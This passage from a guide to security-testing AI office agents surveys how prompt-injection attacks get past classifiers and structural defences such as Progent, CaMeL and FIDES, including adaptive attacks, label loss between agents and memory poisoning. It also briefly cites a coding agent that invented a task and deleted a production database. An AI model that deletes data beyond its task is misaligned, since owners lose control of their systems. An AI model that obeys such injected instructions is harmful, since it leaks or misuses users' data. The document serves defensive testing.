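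Pai's *Evaluating Prompting-Based Defenses Against Domain-Camouflaged Injection Attacks* (2026) followed in June with 3,510 trials on the same tasks. It measured how often the agent reached the attacker's conclusion, which is a better guide to harm than how often attacks are detected. The table shows some of the results for camouflaged attacks, in per cent. The utility figures also include trials with override commands.

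| Defence | Claude Haiku 4.5: ASR | Utility | Llama 3.1 8B: ASR | Utility | Gemini 2.0 Flash: ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4 | 94.4 | 22.2 | 75.0 | 21.1 | 72.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 11.1 | 77.8 | 24.4 | 64.4 | 20.0 | 64.4 |
| Paraphrasing | 4.4 | 97.2 | 10.0 | 87.2 | 3.3 | 78.3 |

Llama Guard 4, a later version of Meta's classifier, made little difference to the attacks, and the small changes may be due to chance because each model had only 45 camouflaged trials. But it reduced utility on every model, because the software blocked whole documents, including the parts the user needed. Every document in the trials contained an injection, so false alarms can't explain the loss, and even a correct detection can stop legitimate work.

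Paraphrasing was the most effective single defence. A language model rewrites the document in neutral language before the agent reads it, which removes much of the authoritative phrasing that the attack relies on. However, Pai's attacker did not adapt to the paraphrasing, whereas the attacker in the older study by Zhan and colleagues did and had much more success. Pai's documents were also synthetic and short.

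The absolute rates are uncertain too. Camouflaged attacks on undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded 65.9% of the time in the May paper and 21.1% in the June paper, although the tasks were the same. Comparisons within each paper are more reliable. In the June paper, for instance, override commands never succeeded against undefended Claude Haiku 4.5, but camouflaged attacks succeeded 14.4% of the time.

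### Guards trained on chat

A classifier may also fail because its training text looked nothing like the text it screens. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) tested guards, which are classifiers that screen text for an agent, on the responses that agents receive from business software. It has 215 scenarios across simulated copies of 24 services, including Gmail, Slack and Salesforce. In each scenario, an honest user makes a request that leaves something open, such as who should receive a reply, and the injected text fills the gap in the attacker's favour. A language model writes a new attack for each run and can revise it up to four times.

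With no guard, attacks succeeded in 32% of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 81% against Gemini 3 Flash. A random set of scenarios would give lower rates, because Dingeto and Leeney kept only scenarios that had already worked, at least partly, against Claude Haiku 4.5.

They then gave five guards 133 tool responses that contained attacks and 110 that were harmless. Four of the guards were existing products whose developers had not trained them on injections in tool responses. The fifth, AgentRedGuard, was their own:

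| Guard | Attacks detected | Harmless responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0% | 0% |
| WildGuard | 1.5% | 0% |
| Protect AI | 9.8% | 13.6% |
| AgentRedGuard | 99.2% | 0% |

Protect AI's detector flagged harmless responses more often than attacks. Llama Guard and WildGuard are designed to detect harmful content and jailbreaks, so the test used them outside their intended purpose. PromptGuard 2 and Protect AI's detector are designed to detect prompt injection, so their results are more worrying for buyers who rely on product descriptions.

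AgentRedGuard is a small classifier (142 million parameters) that Dingeto and Leeney trained on 660 attacks and 3,070 harmless responses from their own benchmark. The test attacks came through four services left out of the training data. This shows that the guard can handle unfamiliar services, but the same two models wrote both the training and test attacks. When other models wrote the attacks, detection fell to 85.5% for those written by GPT-5.4-mini and 90.0% for those by Gemini 3 Flash. When Dingeto and Leeney left a whole type of attack out of training, the guard caught 82% to 89% of that type.

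Dingeto and Leeney also put the guard in front of three working agents and replayed attacks from scenarios in which the undefended agent had failed at least once. Attack success fell from 86–88% to about 11%, a large drop that is evidence that training on the right kind of text matters a great deal. But nobody rewrote these attacks to get past the guard. Dingeto and Leeney explain that it recognises surface features that many of the attacks share. Because they have released the model, an attacker could revise attacks against a copy until those features were gone.

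The test produced no false alarms on 110 harmless responses, but the true rate could still be as high as 2.7%, by the usual rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials. At that rate, the office assistant's 100,000 documents would produce about 2,700 false alarms. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless documents with no false alarms, and these should be the company's own.

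High detection scores can be misleading. Dingeto and Leeney trained a version of the classifier that read the user's request alongside the tool response, and it scored 100% detection with no false alarms. When they swapped the requests around, it flagged 80% of harmless responses that were paired with a request from the attack scenarios. The classifier had learned to recognise which dataset a request came from, and the original test could not reveal this.

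### Do stacked filters multiply protection?

A supplier might argue that if one filter misses 10% of attacks and a second also misses 10%, the two together miss only 1%. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

The answer is 1% only if the second filter catches the same share of the attacks that got past the first as it does of attacks in general.

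Filters trained on similar examples are likely to miss some of the same attacks. Suppose nine in ten injections are crude and both filters catch them, while the tenth is camouflaged and both miss it. The pair then misses 10% of attacks, the same as each filter alone. An attacker who notices will send only camouflaged injections, and the pair will miss all of them. Adding a second filter also increases false alarms. If each filter wrongly flags 1% of documents and the errors are independent, the pair wrongly flags almost 2%.

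Together, the four existing guard products tested in AgentRedBench would have caught at most 15 of the 133 attacks, or 11%. Individually, they caught 0, 0, 2 and 13, so the combined total would reach 15 only if no two caught the same attack. Stronger detectors have also failed in combination, as in the tests by Nasr and colleagues.

Stacking did help in the April study. Attacks scored 0.9 against each of several defences alone, but no higher than 0.1 when the team combined them, even without the output check. Some of those defences screened the input and others changed what the model read, which gives some reason to expect them to make different mistakes. The reliable way to find out is to attack the whole stack and record which layer stops each attempt.

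### EchoLeak

A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's email and files, shows how layers can fail together in a deployed product. Aim Security found the flaw and named it EchoLeak. GCVE (2025) reproduces its official record, CVE-2025-32711, published in June 2025. According to Microsoft's entry in that record, an outsider could use the flaw to obtain information over a network without an account or any action by the user. Microsoft rated its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

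The EchoLeak attack on Copilot began with an email and ended with internal data leaving the organisation. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that Copilot already had an injection classifier and an output filter, and that neither stopped the attack. Researchers demonstrated the leak, but the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft fixed the service and knew of no attacks on customers.

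A month after the disclosure, Microsoft (2025) published an account of its defences against indirect injection. It calls its classifier, Prompt Shields, a probabilistic defence, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but may miss some. Microsoft therefore designs its products so that an injection that gets through should not harm the customer, for example by blocking known routes for sending data out.

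### What an owner gets from filters

Filters can turn away opportunists who copy published attacks, at least where the filters' training matches the content they read.

Filters can also produce useful alerts. Microsoft sends alerts from Prompt Shields to a console where security staff can compare them with other signs of an attack. This helps staff pick out real attacks among the many false alarms, because an attacker who has to keep trying leaves a pattern. If the office assistant's classifier catches 90% of one sender's injections, fifty attempts will produce about 45 alarms from a single address, which should stand out among a thousand scattered false alarms. However, an attacker who disguises the first email well enough to get past the classifier may not trigger any alarms.

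An alert on a proposed tool call is more serious than an alert on an incoming email. If a filter stops the assistant from emailing a card number to an outsider, the model has already tried to send it. Either the model made a mistake or an injection got past the earlier defences, and both deserve investigation.

A detection rate doesn't measure what happens after a miss. When the classifier misses an email, the agent may ignore the injected instruction or pay the false invoice, depending on its model, the employee's request and the tools it can use. Pai's May results show that detection and harm can be only loosely related. The Llama detector missed about 90% of the camouflaged passages, but they changed the agent's answer in only 11.8% of trials. The override commands were much easier to detect, yet they succeeded more often against the same model, in 18.9% of trials.

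## What do structural defences guarantee, and what is left to test?

Many structural defences work as what security engineers call a reference monitor, a component that decides whether each action may run. One example is the payment software that checks the office assistant's payments against the supplier list. The idea dates from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. As Narisetty and colleagues summarise it, the monitor must check every access, resist tampering and be small enough for people to verify.

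### Fewer permissions, or a person who approves

The simplest limit is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An assistant summarising email doesn't need the payment tool, so the software can withhold it. One defence, Tool Filter, asks a language model at the start which tools the task needs and removes the rest. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) counted 152 successful injections on AgentDojo against an undefended GPT-4o agent and 20 against the same agent with Tool Filter. But removing tools can't help when the employee asks for a payment, because the assistant then needs the payment tool and could use it to pay anyone.

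The software can also hold each payment until a person approves it. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of such requests and that attackers can manipulate them. Suppose the employee sees the message "Pay the cleaning firm £480?" The firm and the amount are right, but the screen doesn't show the account number, which belongs to a thief. The employee will probably approve, especially if this is the fortieth request of the month.

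### Rules for each call

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) limits individual calls as well as whole tools. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. For the cleaning invoice, a rule could allow a payment only if the payee is the cleaning firm and the amount is at most £500. Ordinary code checks each call against the rules before the call runs, and "forbid" rules take priority over "allow" rules. The code blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an error message, so the agent can carry on with the rest of the task.

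A company can write permanent rules by hand, but nobody can write new ones for every request an employee makes. Progent therefore has a language model write the rules for each task from the employee's request, before the agent has read anything untrusted. The agent may later need more permissions, for example if the request was to work through a to-do list. The language model can then propose new rules, but by then an attacker's text may influence what it proposes.

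Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new policy *P*′ satisfies

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

A new policy takes effect at once if it allows nothing that the old one didn't. Otherwise it needs approval. Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the agent's permissions can't grow unless somebody approves. The guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the original rules or by the approver.

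On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, Progent reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 39.9% to 1.0%. In that test, the software automatically approved every expansion to imitate a careless user, so monotonic confinement ruled nothing out. The low ASR came from the rules the language model wrote. The ASR was 2.5% when the first policy stayed in force for the whole task, and 0% when a person reviewed the policies. Only 6% of the proposed updates were expansions, which suggests reviewing them would be manageable, although the person also had to review the first policy for each task.

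### Planning before reading

Progent's rules can inspect the account number in a payment call but not where the number came from, as Narisetty and colleagues point out. CaMeL does keep track of this. Edoardo Debenedetti, who also led the work on AgentDojo, published it with colleagues in 2025. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the agent's work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works. For the cleaning invoice, the steps would be:

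1. A planning model receives the employee's request and a description of the tools, but no email. It writes a short Python program that finds the firm's latest invoice, extracts the amount and account number, and makes the payment.
2. An interpreter runs the program. At the extraction step it gives the email to a second model, which has no tools.
3. The second model returns the amount and account number. The interpreter stores them without showing them to the planning model, and records that they came from an email.
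4. Before the payment runs, the interpreter checks the amount, the account number and their origin against the company's policy.

If the email also contains an instruction to share the finance folder, the agent can't follow it, because the program has no step that shares files. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can affect which planned branch the program takes, but can't add a new one.

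The email can still supply a thief's account number, and only the policy can stop that payment. For example, the policy could refuse any account number that came from an email, so the program would have to take it from the supplier list. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) makes a similar point about sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach. If the sandbox lets an agent send email, an injection can hide confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can refuse to send that message because of where its contents came from.

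### Labels that follow the data

CaMeL commits to a program in advance. FIDES, the design that Costa and colleagues developed at Microsoft, keeps the usual loop, in which the model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one. Its protection comes from labels. Each piece of data has an integrity label, which is either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists who may read it. Anything the agent makes from several pieces inherits the strictest labels:

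readers(*x* combined with *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

If Ann, Bo and Cy may read a contract, and Bo, Cy and Dee may read an invoice, then only Bo and Cy may read a summary of both. The summary is untrusted if either document is untrusted.

The policy has two main rules. A consequential call may run only if the decision to make it rests on trusted data. A call that sends data may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

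On their own, these rules would block much ordinary work. Once the model has read one untrusted email, everything it writes counts as untrusted, so it can't pay anyone. FIDES therefore replaces untrusted text with a placeholder, which the model can pass to a tool without seeing the text. If the task requires information from the text, the model can send a question to a second model that has no tools, and the software can restrict the answer to yes or no. An attacker can convey little through a single yes or no, so a policy may let the first model act on it.

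The labels follow data that the agent copies or transforms directly. Someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something confidential. An email can also cause the second model to return a false or empty summary, which the agent then sends to the right person.

With the policies in force, Costa and colleagues found no successful injections on AgentDojo. AgentDojo's scoring code counted three, but the team dismissed them after inspecting them by hand. In some of the cases they dismissed across the study, the attacker got the agent to send a Slack message that the policy allowed. Their labelling also made a result of zero likely, because they marked as untrusted every data field that any of AgentDojo's attacks used. A company labelling its own data can't know which fields future attacks will use.

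### Four premises

The guarantee behind all these designs is a short argument with four premises:

1. Every consequential action passes through the check.
2. The policy forbids every harmful action.
3. The data have the right labels, if the policy uses labels.
4. An attacker can't alter the check or the lists it relies on.

If all four premises are true, no harmful action runs, whatever the email contains and however badly it misleads the model. A classifier can't guarantee this, because its output depends on the text. But the premises are claims about a particular deployment, and the office assistant's invoice payments show how each could be false.

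**The guarantee holds only if every action goes through the check.** Suppose the company checks every call to the payment tool, but its accounting system also pays any invoice that staff forward to a certain address. The assistant can send email, so it can cause a payment without calling the payment tool. Shi and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in Progent. When it runs as a proxy between an existing agent and its external tools, it doesn't cover tools built into the agent.

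**The policy forbids every harmful action.** A rule might compare the payee's name with the supplier list and ignore the account number. That mistake is easy to fix, but this premise can probably never be entirely true, because a harmful call can be identical to a legitimate one. If the cleaning firm bills £480 for work it never did, a £500 limit won't stop the payment. The Progent paper excludes attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, such as persuading an agent to choose a particular product from several valid options.

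**The guarantees assume that the labels are right.** An employee might save a stranger's invoice in the finance folder, where the labelling rule treats every file as trusted. Narisetty and colleagues note that the designs generally trust whatever the user types, which may include text pasted from elsewhere, and that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it. According to work that Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss, CaMeL's interpreter can also leave a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it.

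**The guarantee holds only if an attacker can't alter the check.** If the supplier list is a shared spreadsheet that the assistant can edit, an injection that adds a row to it would make the next false invoice pass. Progent's policy updates change the rules by design, so their safety depends on whoever approves expansions of the policy.

Even if all four premises are true, the guarantee covers only actions. If an email leads the assistant to report falsely that an overdue invoice has already been sent for payment, there is no tool call to check. CaMeL is explicitly not designed to prevent this kind of harm.

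### An adaptive attack on Progent

Most of the evidence for these designs comes from fixed attacks. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an attack written with knowledge of the defence. They aimed it at the language model that updates Progent's policy, the part of the system that an email can influence. The injected text presented the harmful action as a routine, already authorised step, in the hope that the model would update the policy to allow it.

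The agent and the policy writer both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The team used the first eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments, combined them with every injection task, and ran the whole test three times. The table shows the average ASR in per cent:

| Environment | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
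| Banking | 19.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Slack | 58.3 | 10.8 | 4.2 |
| Workspace | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mean | 25.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |

The adaptive attack did no better than the standard one overall. That is encouraging after the results for detectors, and Progent's designers found something similar on GPT-4o, where their own adaptive attacks succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time. But the attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the polite wording meant to persuade the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey.

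They also note that they used a single handwritten attack template, didn't optimise it, and didn't try an attack that uses only permitted actions, which is the kind Progent's guarantee doesn't cover. The Workspace result doesn't show whether the defence works, because the small model ignored those injections even without the defence. Excluding Workspace, the three means are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

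In this setting, utility under the standard attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1% with Progent, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. All four researchers work at LaunchSafe, which builds agent security tools on the same principle.

### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

AgentDojo can understate how much structural defences reduce task completion. CaMeL completed 77% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, but an agent can plan most of those tasks in full before it reads anything. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through.

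They built a benchmark of 60 tasks in which the agent always has to do so, with 560 security cases. The tasks involve shopping, software projects and daily life, and take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page that asks the customer to log in first. A defence that ignores every instruction in outside content will therefore fail the task. The table shows the results for two models in per cent, with utility measured when there was no attack:

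| Defence | GPT-4o: utility | ASR | Gemini 2.5 Pro: utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3 | 37.8 | 51.7 | 20.6 |
| Tool Filter | 8.3 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| CaMeL | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Progent | 6.7 | 1.7 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| DRIFT | 30.0 | 0.8 | 36.7 | 1.1 |

CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn, so its attack success rate (ASR) of zero is not evidence that it resists attacks. Its utility of zero was also largely predictable, because a program written in advance can't handle any of AgentDyn's tasks. A real office assistant's work probably falls between AgentDojo and AgentDyn. It includes tasks that are easy to plan, such as paying a known supplier's monthly invoice, as well as open-ended requests like "deal with whatever is in my inbox".

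Progent is designed to handle changing plans, but it set permissions poorly when there were many tools. Its errors accumulated over long tasks until it blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT also plans in advance, but a second component can approve departures from the plan. DRIFT kept more utility than the other structural defences. Three of the six researchers behind AgentDyn also developed DRIFT.

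Li and colleagues instructed the agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, because agents that stopped to ask left tasks incomplete. An office assistant could ask, and might then complete more of its work, but it would sometimes interrupt the user.

The utility figures are more informative than the ASRs, which come from one published attack template. Li and colleagues say their attacks are fairly weak against the latest models, so they concentrated on older ones. They conclude that training the model may be more practical than structural defence, because Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, had a utility of 55.0% and an ASR of only 9.0%. But Meta SecAlign is one of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke with an adaptive attacker, so a company that chose it because of its AgentDyn results would be relying on another static test.

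### Defences rebuilt for another agent

A company that wants to use one of these designs may have to rebuild it for its own agent, and the rebuilt version may lose the protection. In *INFUSE* (October 2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues tested agents that act only by typing commands into a computer's shell. Progent's rules refer to the names and arguments of tools, but these agents use one tool for every action, and its argument is free text. The team therefore wrote a version of Progent that splits each command into parts and compares them with a list of permitted operations. They also built a defence they call CaMeL-style, which sets its policy from the user's request alone, as CaMeL does, but has no special interpreter or second model.

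They tested both defences with five models, using 200 combinations of attack and task for each model and defence. The table shows the ASR in per cent:

| Model | No defence | CaMeL-style | Adapted Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 31.5 | 35.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 32.7 | 31.9 | 30.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.5 | 43.0 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.5 | 55.2 | 63.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5 | 9.2 | 27.1 |

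Neither defence reduced ASR by an amount that the team could distinguish from chance. The only clear change was an increase with the adapted Progent on Claude Sonnet 4.6. That result calls for caution because a cost limit had cut short the runs behind Sonnet's low ASR in the main benchmark. The adapted Progent also reduced utility by 64% to 75% on three of the four models where the team measured it.

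Nguyen and colleagues limit their conclusion to their own adaptations, and their scoring is another reason not to apply it to the originals. A language model judged whether each attack had succeeded, with instructions to count an agent as compromised if it followed the injection even in part. Under the matching guide for human annotators, unsuccessful attempts also counted. An agent that tried a forbidden command and was blocked could therefore have been scored as a success for the attacker. This is a reasonable way to measure how often a model follows injections, but a structural defence is supposed to prevent harm even when the model follows one, and this score may not distinguish blocked attempts from harmful ones.

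The study still matters to buyers because a supplier may describe a product as based on Progent or CaMeL, and the published results for those designs don't show that the product works.

### When one agent gives orders to another

Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues argue in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that individually safe agents can form an unsafe system. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated this for CaMeL in October 2026. Their system had one agent that queried a database, another that sent messages, and a coordinator that instructed both. All three ran on GPT-5.2, and CaMeL protected each of them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the details to an outsider.

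The database agent and the coordinator both treated the retrieved text as untrusted data, and neither changed its plan. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent. CaMeL treats whatever an agent's user says as trusted, and the messaging agent's user was the coordinator, so the text lost its untrusted label. The messaging agent's planning model treated the attacker's instruction as part of the request and added a step that emailed the details to the outsider. The team also proves that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, this weakness exists in any hierarchy of two or more such agents in which some tool returns untrusted data.

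Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents one channel for instructions, which can't include anything that came from a tool, and a separate channel for data, which is hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. The team compared the designs on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 cases for each model and design. Averaged over five models, the ASR was 12.9% with no CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents passed from one agent to another.

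The averages combine models with very different results. Without protection, ASR was 36.1% for GPT-4.1 and zero for GPT-5.5, so the defences had nothing to prevent on GPT-5.5. The attacks were also fixed, and the team set no security policies in any of the tests. The results therefore concern attacks that add steps to a plan. This set-up would not have stopped an attack that put a false account number in a payment already in the plan.

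In the same study, CaMeL reduced utility on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced utility for those two by less than one additional point. Better models seem to write programs that account for more of the situations that might arise. Most of the remaining failures occurred because the agent had to commit to a plan before it saw the data, the same difficulty that AgentDyn exposed.

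### What the tester does instead

For narrow tasks with serious consequences, an enforced limit is worth more than a good detection rate. If payment software blocks transfers to any account that isn't on the supplier list, an attacker can't get round the limit by rewording an email. Such limits are harder to set for open-ended tasks. Narisetty and colleagues regard tasks in which untrusted content has to lead to a consequential action as the deepest open problem in the field. For now, an owner has to choose between loose rules, frequent approval requests and an assistant that leaves work undone.

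Where a fixed rule does apply, the tester can assume that the model obeys the attacker completely and submit the harmful call directly to the check, without guessing what wording might fool the model. For the office assistant, this call could be a payment to an unlisted account, or one that combines a listed supplier's name with a different account number. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so one refusal shows that the check will keep refusing that call as long as the rules and lists stay the same. Establishing a classifier's error rate would take thousands of samples.

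The tester then spends most of the effort checking the premises of the guarantee. The tester looks for other ways to cause a payment, such as the forwarding address, and checks whether the assistant's own permissions let it edit the supplier list. If the design uses labels, the tester follows a real invoice from the inbox to the payment call and reads its label at each stage. If the company uses several agents, the test has to include the points where one passes text to another.

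Attack wording still matters wherever a model or a person makes part of the decision. In Progent, a language model writes the rules. In CaMeL and FIDES, a model extracts the amount from the invoice, and a carefully worded invoice might make the model return the wrong amount. An employee who approves payments can also fall for a plausible story. These parts need testing against an adaptive attacker as much as any classifier does.

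The tester should also run the company's ordinary tasks with the defence switched on. If the assistant fails at half of them, the owner will probably relax the rules within weeks, and the test results will then no longer apply to the configuration in use.

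## Which tools, permissions and data paths must a test cover?

For an outsider's email to make the office assistant share the finance folder, the assistant has to read the email, the model has to follow the instruction in it, and the sharing call has to take effect. The chance of harm along that path is

P(harm) = P(read) × P(followed, given read) × P(takes effect, given followed)

A test of the bare model can estimate only the middle term. What employees ask for determines whether the assistant reads the email, and the assistant's permissions determine whether the call takes effect. The last term is zero at a company where the assistant can't share files, but it could be close to one at another company that uses the same model.

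How often attacks succeed also varies by path. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 120 test cases in simulated workplaces such as a law office and a finance team. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Attacks succeeded in 20.0% of cases when the text was on a web page, 45.0% when it was in an email and 55.0% when it was in a skill file, which holds instructions the agent loads for a particular kind of work. Success varied even more with the attack's goal. Attacks that aimed to leak data succeeded 65% of the time, but no attack got the agent to forward credentials or do anything destructive, so a test of destructive actions alone would have found no successful attacks.

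### Does a model's robustness carry over?

A buyer might object that most of an agent's paths don't need separate tests, because the developer has already tested the model against injections and a model that resists them in one agent should resist them in another.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models worked on others 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models seldom worked on stronger ones. A model's family and training mattered more than its general ability. Wei and colleagues ran five models in OpenClaw and found the same order from safest to most vulnerable for skill files, email and web pages.

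Weaknesses can also carry over from one agent framework (the software that runs the loop around the model) to another. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) tested a Qwen3.5 model on 142 phone tasks, first in a simple framework and then in one with planning, memory and error recovery. Attacks in the second framework succeeded in 52.3% of the tasks that could be scored, at least as often as in the first. According to the paper, a framework with approval gates or strict permissions might give a different result.

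But a ranking of models doesn't show how often attacks will succeed on a particular path. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, indirect attacks on Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 0.0% of the time in research tasks and 56.0% in coding tasks. The framework also seemed to matter. With GPT-5.2, the attack success rate was 46.7% in OpenAI's Agents SDK and 35.6% in OpenClaw. That gap may be exaggerated, because Chen and colleagues tuned the attacks on a stand-in agent, such as GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's framework, and then replayed them unchanged. Attacks tuned that way would probably work best in OpenAI's framework.

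Wei and colleagues ran Sonnet 4.6 in three frameworks and found overall attack success rates of 40.0%, 45.8% and 48.6%. In one of them, Nanobot, attacks succeeded more often through email than through skill files (62.5% against 50.0%), the reverse of the order in OpenClaw. Each of these two rates comes from only 40 cases, so some of the difference could be due to chance. Nguyen and colleagues replayed successful attacks in other frameworks with the same model and task, and caution that even the ranking of models may not hold across frameworks. This doesn't contradict the stable ranking in *ClawSafety*, because Wei and colleagues compared the five models only in OpenClaw.

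The objection would hold if some model never followed an injected instruction, because the middle term would then be zero on every path. But competitors got all 13 models to follow injected instructions, so for now a model's test results may be a good reason to choose it, but the agent still needs testing.

### What should coverage include?

1. Every source that outsiders can write to, including its less obvious fields. Nguyen and colleagues planted attacks in file names, configuration files, terminal output and archives as well as in ordinary file contents. For the office assistant, an invitation's title and location count as well as its description. So does anything the owner installs from outside. For Gemini 3 Pro in Google's framework, Chen and colleagues report an ASR of 26.7% for attacks in data such as emails, 63.4% for attacks in tool descriptions and 83.3% for attacks in skills.

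2. Every consequential tool, with the permissions it really has. The assistant may use the employee's account, which might open folders that nobody had in mind when they set it up. A test based on what the assistant is supposed to do will miss these.

3. Combinations of sources, and chains of actions across services. Against GPT-5.2 in OpenAI's framework, attacks through tool descriptions alone succeeded 50.1% of the time, and those that also used content in the environment succeeded 65.6% of the time. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. One attack in the collection spread its parts over an email, a Slack message and a calendar note, each harmless on its own, and ended in a payment to the attacker.

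4. Stored memory. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text entered its long-term memory and affected its behaviour weeks later. A test that ends with the session can't detect this. The tester has to start a new session, without the original text, and see what the agent does.

5. Other agents that it exchanges messages with. As the CaMeL experiments showed, text can lose its untrusted label when one agent passes it to another.

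6. Disclosures as well as actions. An agent can leak data without using any tool that its owner thinks of as consequential. Even requesting a web page sends the requested address to whoever runs the site, so the tester needs to watch everything that leaves the system.

7. The defences, switched on and configured as they are in use. A defence may close some paths and leave others open. It can also add a new component to attack, like the language model that writes Progent's rules.

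8. Legitimate tasks. On customer-management tasks, Chen and colleagues measured an indirect ASR of 9.3% for the open model GPT-OSS-120B and 53.8% for GPT-5.4. The open model looks much safer until one sees that it completed only 4.2% of ordinary tasks in that field, while GPT-5.4 completed 78.8%.

### Comparison with the OWASP list

OWASP, an open-source security community known for its lists of common software risks, published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 with help from more than 100 contributors (OWASP, 2025). The list is a natural checklist for testers. The table gives each category's meaning, condensed from Sotiropoulos's slides, and the closest item in the coverage list above.

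| OWASP category | Meaning | Closest coverage item |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Planted text changes what the agent tries to do | Sources |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully | Tools and permissions |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with inherited or leaked credentials | Tools and permissions |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | A third-party tool, model or prompt brings in the attack | Sources |
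| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Tools and permissions |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted text affects later tasks | Stored memory |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents | Other agents |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through connected agents | Chains and other agents |
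| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | Misleading output persuades a person to approve something harmful | Defences, if a person approves actions |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose | Legitimate tasks, in part |

OWASP's list adds most in the last row. Sotiropoulos's example is a coding agent at Replit that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. No attacker was involved, so a tester who only planted hostile text would be unlikely to find that failure. Running legitimate tasks and watching for harmful side effects gives the tester some chance of finding it.

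OWASP's list is a list of risks, so it has no category for whether the defences were on or whether the agent could still do its job, and it can't serve as a test plan on its own. The categories also overlap. The email that gets the finance folder shared is both a goal hijack and a misuse of a tool. A supplier could run one attack for each category and truthfully report that it had tested all ten. For the office assistant, Agent Goal Hijack alone includes every combination of source and action, so the supplier could leave nearly all of them untested.

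The evidence behind the categories is uneven too. In their launch post for the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) call the risks the "lived experience" of early adopters, but they name a case for only six of the ten. Researchers demonstrated one of the six, EchoLeak, but no attack on customers is known. The four risks without a named case are privilege abuse, communication between agents, cascading failures and misplaced human trust. An owner with a single agent and little time could reasonably give cascading failures low priority, but not privilege abuse, since almost every agent has someone's credentials.

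The agentic list is separate from OWASP's older Top 10 for LLM applications. OWASP (2026) updated the older list in September and added an Agent Control Standard for securing agents.

### A grid for the office assistant

The office assistant has four untrusted sources and five consequential actions, which makes 4 × 5 = 20 source-action pairs. If the tester tries six types of technique on each pair, such as a blunt command or a request disguised as routine business, the test covers 20 × 6 = 120 combinations.

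The grid changes when the assistant's permissions change. If the owner removes the assistant's permission to delete files, the grid loses four pairs and their 24 cells. This applies only if software outside the model enforces the change, so telling the model not to delete files doesn't remove any cells.

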